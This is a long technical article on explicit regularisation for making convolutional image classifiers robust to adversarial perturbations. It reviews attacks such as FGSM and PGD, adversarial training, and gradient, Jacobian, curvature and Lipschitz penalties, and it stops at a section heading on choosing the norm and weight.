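# Explicit regularisation for adversarially robust convolutional networks

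## Why convolutional networks are fragile and what a regulariser is meant to change

Explicit regularisation for adversarial robustness trains image classifiers so that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to a picture do not alter the predicted class. It adds a term to the training objective that penalises a property researchers suspect of making the classifier fragile. Most of this work concerns convolutional networks, which label ordinary photographs well. However, an attacker can make them fail on almost any photograph with a change too faint for a person to notice.

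### From pixels to a loss

A colour photograph enters a network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A convolutional layer passes a set of small filters over this grid. At every position, it multiplies the nearby numbers by the filter's weights, which stay the same across the image, and adds up the products. This operation is linear, and a stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer, so designers put a nonlinearity after each convolutional layer, usually ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The last layer outputs the logits, one score per class. The network predicts the class with the highest logit, and a fixed formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. The logit margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class.

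The weights start out random. Training adjusts them to lower a loss, normally the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Stochastic gradient descent takes a small batch of labelled images, computes how the loss changes with each weight, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times. The finished network's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly. Training does not measure how the network behaves on images close to the training images but not among them.

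### Changes too small to see

Christian Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) for an input deliberately altered slightly to make a classifier err. They could switch a network's prediction to any class they chose with changes that people could not see. The altered images also tended to fool other networks, including ones with a different number of layers or different training data, so the weakness was not specific to one set of weights.

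Measuring a network's fragility requires a threat model, which is the set of changes an attacker may make to the input. Usually this is every change of size at most ε. Size is most often measured in the ℓ∞ norm, where ε limits the change to each value, or the ℓ2 norm, where it limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. An ordinary digital image stores each colour value in 8 bits, so the smallest possible step is 1/255 of the range, and the common ℓ∞ setting of ε = 4/255 lets every value move by up to four steps. This is a very small change per pixel, but a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and the attacker may change all of them at once.

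This is the core of the explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). Suppose a linear score is the sum of wᵢxᵢ over n inputs, and the weights have average magnitude m. If we add ε to every input with a positive weight and −ε to every input with a negative one, the score rises by εmn. Each input changes only slightly, but the total effect grows in proportion to n. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out, and if the weights are equal in size, it typically changes the score by only about εm√n. For the image above, √n is 388, so the chosen change is roughly 388 times as effective as a random one. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved that a gap of order √n also holds for nonlinear classifiers if the boundary between the classes does not bend too sharply, and its measurements on deep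 networks agreed with the prediction.

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it is close enough to linear over short distances for the same attack to work. The input gradient, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to the pixels, takes the place of the weights. Their fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε along the sign of that gradient. With ε = 0.1, it raised a convolutional network's error rate to 87.15% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. Training on randomly perturbed images helped little. On the MNIST handwritten digits, a network trained with random noise of ±ε on each pixel misclassified 86.2% of the adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

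Recent theory suggests that convolutional networks are fragile even before training. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied two-class convolutional networks with random weights. With high probability, the output has size at most some constant a, and its gradient with respect to the image has length at least some constant C. Within a distance of 2a/C of the image, that gradient changes by at most C/3, so its length stays at least 2C/3. Moving the image by 2a/C along the gradient, in the direction that pushes the output towards the opposite sign, therefore shifts the output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, and the sign flips. This distance does not grow with the number of values d in the image, while the length of a typical image grows like √d. The change needed therefore shrinks like 1/√d relative to the image,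 and a single gradient step finds it. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, layer widths that do not grow too much, and a smooth activation, which excludes ReLU, although Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that ReLU networks behave the same way. The theorem covers only random weights, so it does not show that trained networks must be fragile, but it indicates that training would have to make the output large relative to the gradient.

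### Attack and defence as a min-max problem

Stronger attacks take many small steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent, or PGD, the reference method. It starts at a random point within ε of the image and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ),

where L is the loss, θ the weights, y the correct label and α the step size. The projection Π moves the result back inside the permitted region whenever a step has left it. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and ε. Any such figure is an upper limit, because a better attack may find errors that the first one missed. For that reason researchers now mostly report results under AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of attacks that serves as the standard test.

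An ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network of 50 layers, can lose all its accuracy under attack. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) tested one on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with a thousand classes. It classified 76.35% of the clean images correctly, but 0.00% under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255. A vision transformer, a newer design, was no safer by default, and its accuracy fell from 84.84% to zero.

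The best-known defence is adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues wrote as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximisation is the attack, which PGD solves approximately for each image in the batch. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the altered images. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, their network reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy under twenty PGD steps, while the same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2% clean accuracy. In the ImageNet comparison by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of 63.99% and a robust accuracy of 34.96%. The defence works, but it lowers clean accuracy and slows training. With three attack steps per update, the same researchers measured almost four times the running time of ordinary training on a transformer.

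### Adding a penalty to the loss

An explicit regulariser is an attempt to get the robustness more directly. The trainer minimises

L(θ) + λ · Ω(θ),

where Ω is a penalty that measures an unwanted property of the network and the weight λ sets how much additional loss on the training images is worth paying to reduce it. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training. If λ is too large, the cheapest solution may be a network that hardly responds to its input at all. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes explicit regularisation as the "most straightforward way" to make a classifier more robust, and the idea is certainly simple. The difficulty is in choosing Ω.

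A regulariser is meant to enlarge the margin, the distance in input space from an image to the nearest point where the predicted class changes. Computing the margin exactly is intractable for a deep network, so most penalties act on something easier to compute. Some shrink the input gradient or the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of all logits with respect to all pixels. Others reduce the curvature, meaning how fast the input gradient changes as the image changes. Still others limit the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can amplify the distance between two inputs.

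Penalties designed for other purposes do not do this job. Goodfellow and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting, brought no significant reduction in vulnerability. They also worked out how a penalty on weight size relates to adversarial training, in a case simple enough to solve exactly. For a linear two-class model with labels y = ±1 and the loss ζ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ), training on the worst change within ε in the ℓ∞ norm means minimising

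ζ( ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b) ),

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Classical L1 weight decay instead minimises ζ(−y(w·x + b)) + λ‖w‖₁. The two objectives contain the same quantity in different places. Inside the loss, its influence fades once the model classifies an image with room to spare. Outside, it never fades, and in a deep network it greatly overstates the damage an attacker could do. On MNIST, adversarial training with ε = 0.25 gave good results, while a weight-decay coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer was already so large that the training error stuck above 5%. Smaller coefficients brought no benefit. An added penalty can thus cost accuracy in return for protection against changes that no attacker could make, and every explicit regulariser runs that risk to some degree.

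Implicit regularisation covers everything else that steers training towards one solution rather than another, including the randomness of gradient descent, early stopping and the architecture. The distinction matters when judging what a penalty has achieved. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with a penalty on the input gradient, once with ReLU and once with the smooth activation GELU, using the same recipe and penalty weight. The ReLU version lost much of its clean accuracy and gained hardly any robustness, while the GELU version came close to an adversarially trained network in both accuracy and robustness. Comparing a penalised GELU network with an unpenalised ReLU network would therefore credit the penalty alone with an effect that also depends on the activation.

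### Where the hope came from

In early work on adversarial examples, Szegedy's group suspected that the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks was the cause, while Goodfellow's blamed their linearity. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) argued in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* that classifiers are fragile because they are not flexible enough for the difficulty of the task, a view closer to Goodfellow's but more general. This explanation is optimistic, because deep networks are very flexible and might reach a robust solution if training could be made to favour one.

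Their argument rests on a toy task. Each image is a square with d pixels. Images in one class contain a vertical line of brightness 1, and a small constant a is added to every pixel. Images in the other class contain a horizontal line, with a subtracted from every pixel. A person would sort them by the direction of the line. A linear classifier cannot, because each pixel lies on a vertical line exactly as often as on a horizontal one, and the two average images differ only in the faint overall brightness. The classifier

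f(x) = (1/√d) · (sum of all pixels) − 1

uses that brightness. It outputs √d·a for every vertical image and −√d·a for every horizontal one, so it makes no errors. Its weights form a vector of length 1, so the output is also the distance to the boundary, and the margin is √d·a. With a small enough, an invisible change in brightness flips every answer.

More training would not improve robustness as long as the classifier stays linear, because the brightness classifier is already the most robust linear solution. When a linear classifier makes no errors on two equally common classes, the average distance to its boundary is half the difference between the class means, projected onto the direction of the weights. This average cannot exceed √d·a, which is half the distance between the means here.

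A quadratic classifier does far better. For images of two by two pixels (d = 4), with x₁ and x₂ in the left column and x₃ and x₄ in the right, Fawzi and colleagues use

f(x) = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₄,

which factors into (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃). The constant a cancels in each bracket, so overall brightness has no effect. The output is 1 for a vertical line and −1 for a horizontal one, again with zero error. To reach the boundary an attacker must bring one bracket to zero, and the cheapest way is to move two diagonally opposite pixels by one half each, a change of length 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 whatever the value of a. If the line was in the left column, the image now has one full pixel at the top left and half-bright pixels below it and beside it. It lies exactly halfway between a vertical and a horizontal line, and a person could not name its class either. At a = 0.05 the linear classifier has a margin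 of 0.1. Both classifiers have perfect accuracy and one is seven times as robust, so clean accuracy alone cannot tell them apart.

The results on real images are more mixed. Fawzi and colleagues trained support vector machines, an older kind of classifier whose flexibility depends on a kernel function, to tell 4s from 5s in MNIST and aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10. They scaled every image to length 1 and estimated the average ℓ2 margin by searching for the smallest change that flipped the label. For comparison, they computed the average distance from an image to the nearest image of the other class, which was 0.72 for the digits and 0.39 for the photographs.

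| Kernel | Digits: test error | Digits: average margin | Photographs: test error | Photographs: average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Quadratic | 1.0% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Cubic | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15.0% | 0.04 |
| RBF, wide | 1.1% | 0.16 | 16.0% | 0.04 |
| RBF, narrow | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |

The radial basis function (RBF) kernel becomes more flexible as it becomes narrower. On the digits, robustness generally increases with flexibility, and the narrow RBF machine has the lowest error and four times the margin of the linear one. On the photographs, no classifier is robust. The best average margin is 0.06, compared with a class distance of 0.39, and the quadratic machine is slightly worse than the linear one. All these margins are upper estimates because the search may miss a smaller change that alters the classifier's output.

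Fawzi and colleagues concluded that better training could make quadratic classifiers more robust, because the theoretical upper bound on robustness for the photographs was 0.87 and they had measured only 0.03. This inference is weak because the bound is too loose. A classifier that labels its training images correctly cannot have an average margin above the class distance, since the nearest image of the other class already lies across the boundary. That distance is 0.39 for this task, so a bound of 0.87 adds no constraint. It also does not show that any quadratic classifier comes near 0.87. The line task provides better evidence for their conclusion.

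They then trained three convolutional networks on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, with one, two and three convolutional layers of 50 filters each. To make the comparison fair, they held all three at an error of about 35%, stopping training early where necessary. Robustness, measured as the average margin divided by the length of the image, rose markedly from one layer to two and barely at all from two to three. Adding filters to a one-layer network made almost no difference. Two much deeper ImageNet networks, VGG-16 and VGG-19, both scored 0.003, so a change of 0.3% of the image's length was enough, on average, to change the predicted class. Early stopping is an implicit regulariser, so the gain from the second layer may not be due to depth alone. In any case, depth did not make the networks robust, as the result for the 50-layer ResNet-50 confirms.

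Robustness does seem to require flexibility, though. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks assigned every image to the same class, although the same networks were accurate after ordinary training. Larger networks trained against PGD learned the task and withstood the attack better.

Fawzi and colleagues had ended their paper with a similar call for neural network training procedures that specifically take robustness into account. The shorter workshop version, *Fundamental limits on adversarial robustness* (2015), added that harder datasets would need even more flexible classifiers. An explicit regulariser is one way to build robustness into training, and it has to pass two tests.

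A regulariser must leave the network less vulnerable under a strong attack. Weak attacks overstate robustness. The CIFAR-10 network that kept 45.8% accuracy under twenty PGD steps kept 56.1% under the one-step method, and networks that Mądry and colleagues trained only on one-step examples at large ε had no robustness to PGD. The regulariser must also preserve clean accuracy, since a classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust but useless. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at ε = 4/255, the benchmark for both requirements is adversarial training, which raised robust accuracy from zero to about 35% but lowered clean accuracy by about twelve points.

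## Choosing which quantity to penalise

The margin of a deep network is intractable to compute, so most penalties adapt some part of the simple formula for a linear classifier's margin.

### The linear case

A linear two-class classifier computes the score w·x + b and predicts a class from its sign. An attacker who adds δ to the image changes the score by w·δ. The largest change obtainable with a δ of size 1 is the dual norm of w:

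‖w‖* = max of w·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1.

To reach the boundary, the attacker must cancel the whole score, so

margin = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖*.

If the perturbation δ is bounded in the ℓ2 norm, the attacker's best δ points along the weight vector w, and the dual norm is ‖w‖₂. If δ is bounded in the ℓ∞ norm, the best δ follows the signs of the weights, as in the fast gradient sign method, and the dual norm is ‖w‖₁. The penalty that matches an ℓ∞ attack is therefore the ℓ1 norm of the weights.

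The choice of norm can matter a great deal. Two linear classifiers might both give a 10,000-pixel image a score of 1, one with a single weight of 1 and zeros elsewhere, the other with a weight of 0.01 on every pixel. Both weight vectors have an ℓ2 norm of 1, so both classifiers have an ℓ2 margin of 1, and ordinary weight decay, which penalises the squared ℓ2 norm, gives them the same penalty. But their ℓ1 norms are 1 and 100, so their ℓ∞ margins are 1 and 0.01.

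Goodfellow and colleagues objected that a norm added outside the loss never fades, however safely the model classifies an image. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, had already worked out which attacker such a penalty does protect against. A support vector machine uses the hinge loss, max(1 − y(w·x + b), 0), which is zero for examples at least 1 on the correct side and rises linearly below that. Suppose the attacker may disturb all the training examples, but the sizes of the disturbances must add up to at most c. If no linear classifier separates the two classes, the worst total loss for any w and b is exactly

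c‖w‖* + (sum of the hinge losses on the undisturbed examples).

The hinge loss rises by at most one unit for each unit the score falls, so a budget of c can add at most c‖w‖* to the loss. Because the classes are not separable, at least one example is misclassified, and its loss already rises at the full rate. Using the whole budget on that example adds exactly c‖w‖*. Training with the norm penalty is therefore the same problem as training against this attacker.

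Xu and colleagues give the attacker one budget to divide across the training set, whereas the usual threat model for images, which adversarial training uses, allows a change of size ε to every image at once. A separate budget for each image puts the norm inside that image's loss, as in Goodfellow's formula. Xu and colleagues chose the shared budget because they considered simultaneous worst-case disturbances too pessimistic.

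Their theorem also requires classes that no linear classifier can separate, but deep networks can usually fit every training image. In *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) study linear classifiers on separable data. They call a classifier maximally robust if it keeps every training example correct up to the largest possible ε. Among linear classifiers that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side, the maximally robust one has the weights w with the smallest dual norm, ‖w‖*. Using an earlier theorem by Rosset and colleagues, they show that one can find this classifier by minimising an ordinary classification loss plus λ‖w‖* and letting λ shrink towards zero. On separable data, the loss alone can approach zero along many directions as w grows longer. A tiny penalty hardly limits the length of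 w, but it favours the direction that reaches a low loss with the smallest norm, which is the direction with the largest margin.

This result is attractive because training needs neither adversarial examples nor a value of ε, and loses no training accuracy. On synthetic data with more dimensions than examples, the ℓ1 penalty found the classifier most robust to ℓ∞ attacks, and its lead over penalties on other norms grew with the ratio of dimensions to examples. The result does not seem to hold for deep networks. On CIFAR-10, Faghri and colleagues tried TRADES, a variant of adversarial training with a weighted penalty, and robustness fell as they reduced the weight. They suspect that larger models and longer training would change this, but did not test it.

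### The first-order step to deep networks

The same reasoning applies to a deep network close to one image, with the input gradient in place of w:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + ε‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖*.

Against an ℓ∞ attacker, the quantity to penalise is therefore the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) used this expansion to connect gradient penalties with adversarial training. If half the training loss comes from clean images and half from one-step adversarial examples, the total is, to first order, the clean loss plus (ε/2)‖∇ₓL‖*.

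They compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 with six-layer convolutional networks and got nearly the same results. Training against PGD gave a similar trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. Penalising the ℓ1 or the ℓ2 norm also made almost no difference, because the two norms of the input gradient rose and fell together in these networks. The choice of norm may thus matter less for a convolutional network than the linear example suggests. But their attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, or slightly more than 1/255, and a linear approximation is most accurate for such small changes. At ε = 8/255, the gradient can change more between the image and the adversarial example, which the formula doesn't account for.

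### Three penalties on one ReLU network

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *On Connections between Regularizations for Improving DNN Robustness*, compared the common penalties by writing them all in terms of the same few quantities. They began with a ReLU network that has two classes. Around any image there is a region in which the same units stay active, and within it each logit is a linear function of the pixels. Three numbers then describe the network at that image:

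- p is the probability it assigns to the true class.
- ν is the length of the difference between the gradients of the two logits. It gives the fastest rate at which the logit margin can change, and Guo and colleagues call it the local cross-Lipschitz constant.
- μ is the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

If m is the logit margin, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Its first derivative with respect to m is −(1 − p) and its second is p(1 − p). The chain rule turns these into an input gradient of length (1 − p)ν and a Hessian whose only nonzero eigenvalue is p(1 − p)ν². The penalties, leaving out the weight λ, are

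Jacobian: μ²

input gradient: (1 − p)²ν²

curvature: p(1 − p)ν².

In a piecewise-linear network, the curvature at a point comes entirely from the softmax and the loss, because the logits are linear within each region. The curvature penalty is then the squared cross-Lipschitz constant with a different weighting by confidence. The Hessian at a single point does not capture the kinks where linear regions meet.

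The linear formula also gives the margin. Since m = ln(p/(1 − p)), the ℓ2 distance to the boundary is ln(p/(1 − p))/ν, provided that the boundary lies in the same linear region. Guo and colleagues instead estimate it from a second-order expansion of the loss. The loss at the boundary is ln 2, so an attacker must raise it by ξ = ln 2 + ln p, and the estimate is

(1/(pν)) · ( √(1 + 2pξ/(1 − p)) − 1 ).

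The table gives the values for ν = 2, with the Jacobian penalty μ² at its minimum of ν²/2, which occurs when the two logit gradients are exact opposites.

| p | Jacobian penalty | Gradient penalty | Curvature penalty | Exact locally linear margin | Second-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1.099 | 1.335 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0396 | 2.298 | 5.390 |

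At p = 0.9 the second-order estimate is about 22% too high, and at p = 0.99 it is more than twice the true value. It is always too high for a correctly classified image, because the loss is very flat where the network is confident and steepens towards the boundary. An expansion around the image therefore underestimates how quickly the loss will rise. Guo and colleagues describe their formula as a formal guarantee for piecewise linear networks, but an estimate that exceeds the true margin is not a guarantee. The formula is still useful for showing that the margin depends on confidence and ν.

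As confidence rises from p = 0.5 to p = 0.99, the gradient penalty falls by a factor of 2,500 and the curvature penalty by a factor of about 25, while the Jacobian penalty stays the same. A gradient penalty therefore acts almost entirely on images the network classifies with low confidence. This is reasonable if ν is fixed, because a confidently classified image then has a larger margin and needs less protection, but ν may change.

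### Confidence without a larger margin

Doubling all the weights and biases of the last layer doubles every logit without changing their order, so the network assigns the same class to every possible image and all its margins stay the same. For the image with p = 0.9 and ν = 2, however, ν rises to 4 and p to 0.988. The gradient penalty drops from 0.04 to 0.0024, the curvature penalty from 0.36 to 0.19, and the cross-entropy from 0.105 to 0.012. With either penalty, both terms of the training objective improve although the network is no more robust.

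Scaling up the logits lowers the gradient penalty on an image only when p, the probability of the correct class, is above about 0.78, and the curvature penalty only when p is above about 0.92. On misclassified images, it makes the gradient larger. Scaling therefore lowers the penalties on the most images late in training, when a deep network classifies nearly all its training images correctly and confidently. The Jacobian penalty has the opposite weakness, since shrinking the logits lowers it without changing any margin. But smaller logits raise the cross-entropy on correctly classified images, which counteracts the shrinking.

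Large logits can also make a network appear more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that when p is close to 1, every term in the gradient of the cross-entropy is close to zero, and the limited precision of computer arithmetic can round it to exactly zero. An attack that relies on this gradient then has no direction to follow. They attacked a published CIFAR-10 defence with 100 steps of PGD at ε = 0.031, about 8/255, after dividing its logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits gave a much more accurate measure of robustness. This is a case of gradient masking, and a penalty on the input gradient encourages the large logits that can cause it.

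A quantity that does not depend on the scale of the logits avoids the problem. The attack in Croce and Hein's earlier paper, *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), uses the gradients of differences between logits, and multiplying all logits by a constant provably leaves its output unchanged. Dividing the logit margin m by the length ν of its gradient makes a penalty scale-invariant too. Any common factor cancels in m/ν, which is the locally linear estimate of the distance to the decision boundary.

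### Penalising every pair of classes

The input gradient has a further weakness when there are more than two classes. Guo and colleagues derive its general form, which amounts to a weighted sum over the wrong classes. Each term is the gradient of the wrong class's logit minus the gradient of the true class's logit, and its weight is the wrong class's probability. An unlikely class therefore adds little to the sum, even if its boundary is the closest.

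A gradient penalty can put more pressure on a distant decision boundary than on a nearer one. Suppose the true class has probability 0.9, class A has 0.09 and class B has 0.01. Let the logit difference between the true class and A change by at most 1 per unit of distance, and that between the true class and B by at most 4. In the linear approximation, the boundary with A is ln(0.9/0.09)/1 ≈ 2.30 away and the boundary with B is ln(0.9/0.01)/4 ≈ 1.12 away, so an attacker should aim for B. But A contributes 0.09 × 1 = 0.09 to the input gradient and B only 0.01 × 4 = 0.04, so the penalty puts more pressure on the boundary with A.

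Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proposed a penalty that gives every pair of classes the same weight. They started from a guarantee. Suppose that the predicted class leads class j by mⱼ, and that nowhere within distance R of the image can this lead change faster than νⱼ per unit of distance. Then no change smaller than both R and the lowest value of mⱼ/νⱼ can alter the prediction. For a linear classifier νⱼ is constant, R can be as large as we like, and the guarantee equals the exact margin. Their cross-Lipschitz penalty aims to make the rates νⱼ small:

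Ω = (1/(nK²)) · Σᵢ Σₗ,ₘ ‖∇fₗ(xᵢ) − ∇fₘ(xᵢ)‖₂²,

where n is the number of training images, K the number of classes and fₗ the logit of class l. For two classes this is ν²/2, averaged over the images.

The penalty measures the gradients only at the training images, but the guarantee needs a bound over the whole ball of radius R, so a small Ω guarantees nothing. Hein and Andriushchenko computed the bound for kernel methods and for networks with one hidden layer, and found that the computation required grows rapidly with depth. In the one-layer networks, the penalty improved both the guarantees and the measured margins on MNIST, but its results on CIFAR-10 were mixed. They also trained a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with the penalty. The changes needed to fool it were two to three times as large as with weight decay or dropout, but its test error was slightly higher and training took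 ten times as long. They estimated the size of these changes with a search based on a linear approximation, so a stronger attack might find smaller ones.

The Jacobian penalty is closely related, but it also penalises any part shared by all the logits, which affects no decision. Adding the same function to every logit can raise μ² while leaving the predictions, the loss and the cross-Lipschitz penalty unchanged. This difference may not matter much in training. Guo and colleagues prove that, if only the last layer is trainable, penalising μ² or ν²/2 gives the same two-class solution, because the Jacobian penalty drives the shared part to zero. When they fine-tuned whole networks to tell the digit 7 from the digit 1, the two penalties again performed similarly, and the curvature penalty did best at reasonably large penalty weights. The task was very easy and the attacks predate AutoAttack,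 so this is weak evidence for preferring curvature on harder problems.

### Adversarial training as an operator-norm penalty

The Frobenius norm adds up the network's sensitivity in all directions, but an attacker needs only the worst one. The matching quantity is an operator norm of the Jacobian J:

‖J‖ₒₚ = max of ‖Jv‖ over all v with ‖v‖ = 1,

where the norm on v comes from the threat model and the norm on Jv measures the change in the logits. If both are ℓ2 norms, this is the largest singular value of J. The power method finds it by starting from a random v and repeatedly multiplying by J and then by its transpose, rescaling the vector each time. Each round costs one forward and one backward pass through the linearised network.

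A PGD attack makes the same kind of passes as the power method, and Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, proved that the two are equivalent under three conditions. Every change within ε must stay inside one linear region of the network. The attack must maximise the distance between the clean and perturbed logits, in an ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm, instead of the cross-entropy. Its step size must tend to infinity, so that each step replaces the previous direction entirely. Inside a linear region, a perturbation δ changes the logits by exactly Jδ, so the largest possible change is ε‖J‖ₒₚ, which PGD finds by the same iterations as the power method. Adversarial training with this attack is then the same as adding an operator-norm penalty.

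These conditions are strict, and ordinary adversarial training violates at least the condition on the loss because it uses cross-entropy. Roth and colleagues argue that the result holds approximately as long as the Jacobian hardly changes within ε. On CIFAR-10, they found that networks trained adversarially or with the penalty were close to linear up to the ε used in training, while normally trained networks were much less linear. When they tuned the penalties to match the clean accuracy of adversarial training, the local penalty on the largest singular value gave equal robustness in both a seven-layer network and a much larger residual network. Their attack used only ten steps, although they report that more steps did not change their conclusions. Training with the penalty also takes as long as PGD adversarial training.

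Roth and colleagues use the theorem to explain why gradient penalties should fall short against attacks with many steps. The input gradient comes from a single backward pass along a direction that the loss fixes in advance, which is generally a poor approximation to the worst direction. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues nevertheless found gradient penalties as good as PGD training, perhaps because their ε was so small. The GELU network of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the argument, because with only a gradient penalty it came close to adversarial training under AutoAttack at 4/255. The weakness is real, but how much it matters in practice seems to depend on the network.

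Some operator norms are also hard to compute. For an ℓ∞ attacker, finding the largest change in the ℓ2 norm of the logits is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is known. The largest change in any single logit is easy to compute because it is the greatest ℓ1 norm among the logit gradients, as in the linear case. Even for an easy norm, the power method can fail. Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, study the largest change in a single logit under an ℓ2 attack. For the 2-by-2 diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, the correct answer is 2, but the power method converges to 1 from about 29.5% of random starts. Their alternative estimates the length of every row from the matrix's products with random ±1 vectors, then computes the exact length of the row with the largest estimate. Image classifiers generalised better with this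 penalty than with earlier Jacobian penalties, but the attacks they report defending against were on recommender systems.

### Local or global

All the penalties above act at or around the training images. The alternative is to bound the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. A network can amplify a change in its input by at most the product of its layers' largest singular values, provided that its activations, like ReLU, do not amplify changes. This bound holds for test images too, and these singular values do not depend on the data, so one round of the power method per update is usually enough.

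However, the bound can be extremely loose. An ideal robust classifier would keep its logits almost constant around the images of each class and change them sharply in the empty space between classes. Those sharp changes would make its global Lipschitz constant large, even if no image lay near them. Hein and Andriushchenko found that local bounds gave guarantees up to eight times as large as global ones in one-layer networks, and they expected the gap to be larger in deep networks. Roth and colleagues found that penalising the layers' singular values had almost no effect on those of the Jacobian at real images and added little robustness.

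The four families of penalty compare as follows.

| Family | Quantity | Reach | Computing cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient or Jacobian | Size of the input gradient, or a norm of the Jacobian | Local | One extra gradient for the input gradient; several passes for an operator norm | None |
| Margin | Logit margin divided by the size of its gradient | Local | One gradient for each rival class considered | None from the linear estimate; valid if the gradient bound covers the whole ball |
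| Curvature | Largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the loss | Local | At least one gradient at a second point, since the full Hessian is too large to compute | None |
| Layer bounds | Largest amplification by each layer | Global | About one round of the power method per layer and update, whatever the batch size | A valid lower bound on the margin, often very loose |

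## Training with a penalty on the input gradient or the Jacobian

Penalising the input gradient takes less compute than penalising any other local quantity. For years, however, researchers considered this penalty much weaker than adversarial training, and most early results supported that view. In 2024, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced much of this weakness to ReLU.

### Double backpropagation

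Ordinary training differentiates the loss once, with respect to the weights. A gradient penalty already contains a derivative, so training has to differentiate twice, first with respect to the pixels and then with respect to the weights. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced this procedure in the early 1990s under the name double backpropagation, as a way to improve accuracy on unseen data. One training step works as follows:

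1. Run the batch forward through the network and compute the cross-entropy L of each image.
2. Run backward to the pixels to get the input gradient g = ∇ₓL of each image, keeping a record of every operation so that the software can differentiate this pass too.
3. Compute the norm of g for each image and average it over the batch.
4. Add λ times this average to the average cross-entropy.
5. Run backward from the total to the weights, through the operations of both earlier passes, and update the weights.

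In PyTorch, the option `create_graph=True` keeps the record that step 2 requires. Two scaling errors are easy to make. One is to differentiate the batch's average loss instead of its sum, which makes each image's gradient too small by a factor of the batch size. The other is to ignore the scaling of the input. Many networks receive pixel values divided by their standard deviation σ, so an attacker's change of ε becomes ε/σ at the network's input, and the penalty needs the same factor of 1/σ.

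Step 5 involves the second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pixel and every weight, but the software never has to form that enormous table. Let s be the vector of signs of g. The ℓ1 norm of g is s·g, the slope of the loss along s, so

∇_θ‖g‖₁ = ∇_θ( s · ∇ₓL ), with s held fixed.

The input gradient is the derivative of a single number, the loss, so backpropagation computes it efficiently. The fast gradient sign method moves the image along the sign of this gradient, so an ℓ1 penalty on the gradient flattens the loss in exactly the direction of a one-step ℓ∞ attack.

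Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count five passes through the network per batch for training with a gradient penalty by double backpropagation, two for ordinary training and eight for adversarial training with three PGD steps. On a Swin transformer, a type of vision transformer, they measured 1.85 seconds per batch with the gradient penalty, 0.75 with ordinary training and 2.94 with adversarial training. The gradient penalty therefore took about 63% as long as adversarial training.

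### Choosing the norm and the weight

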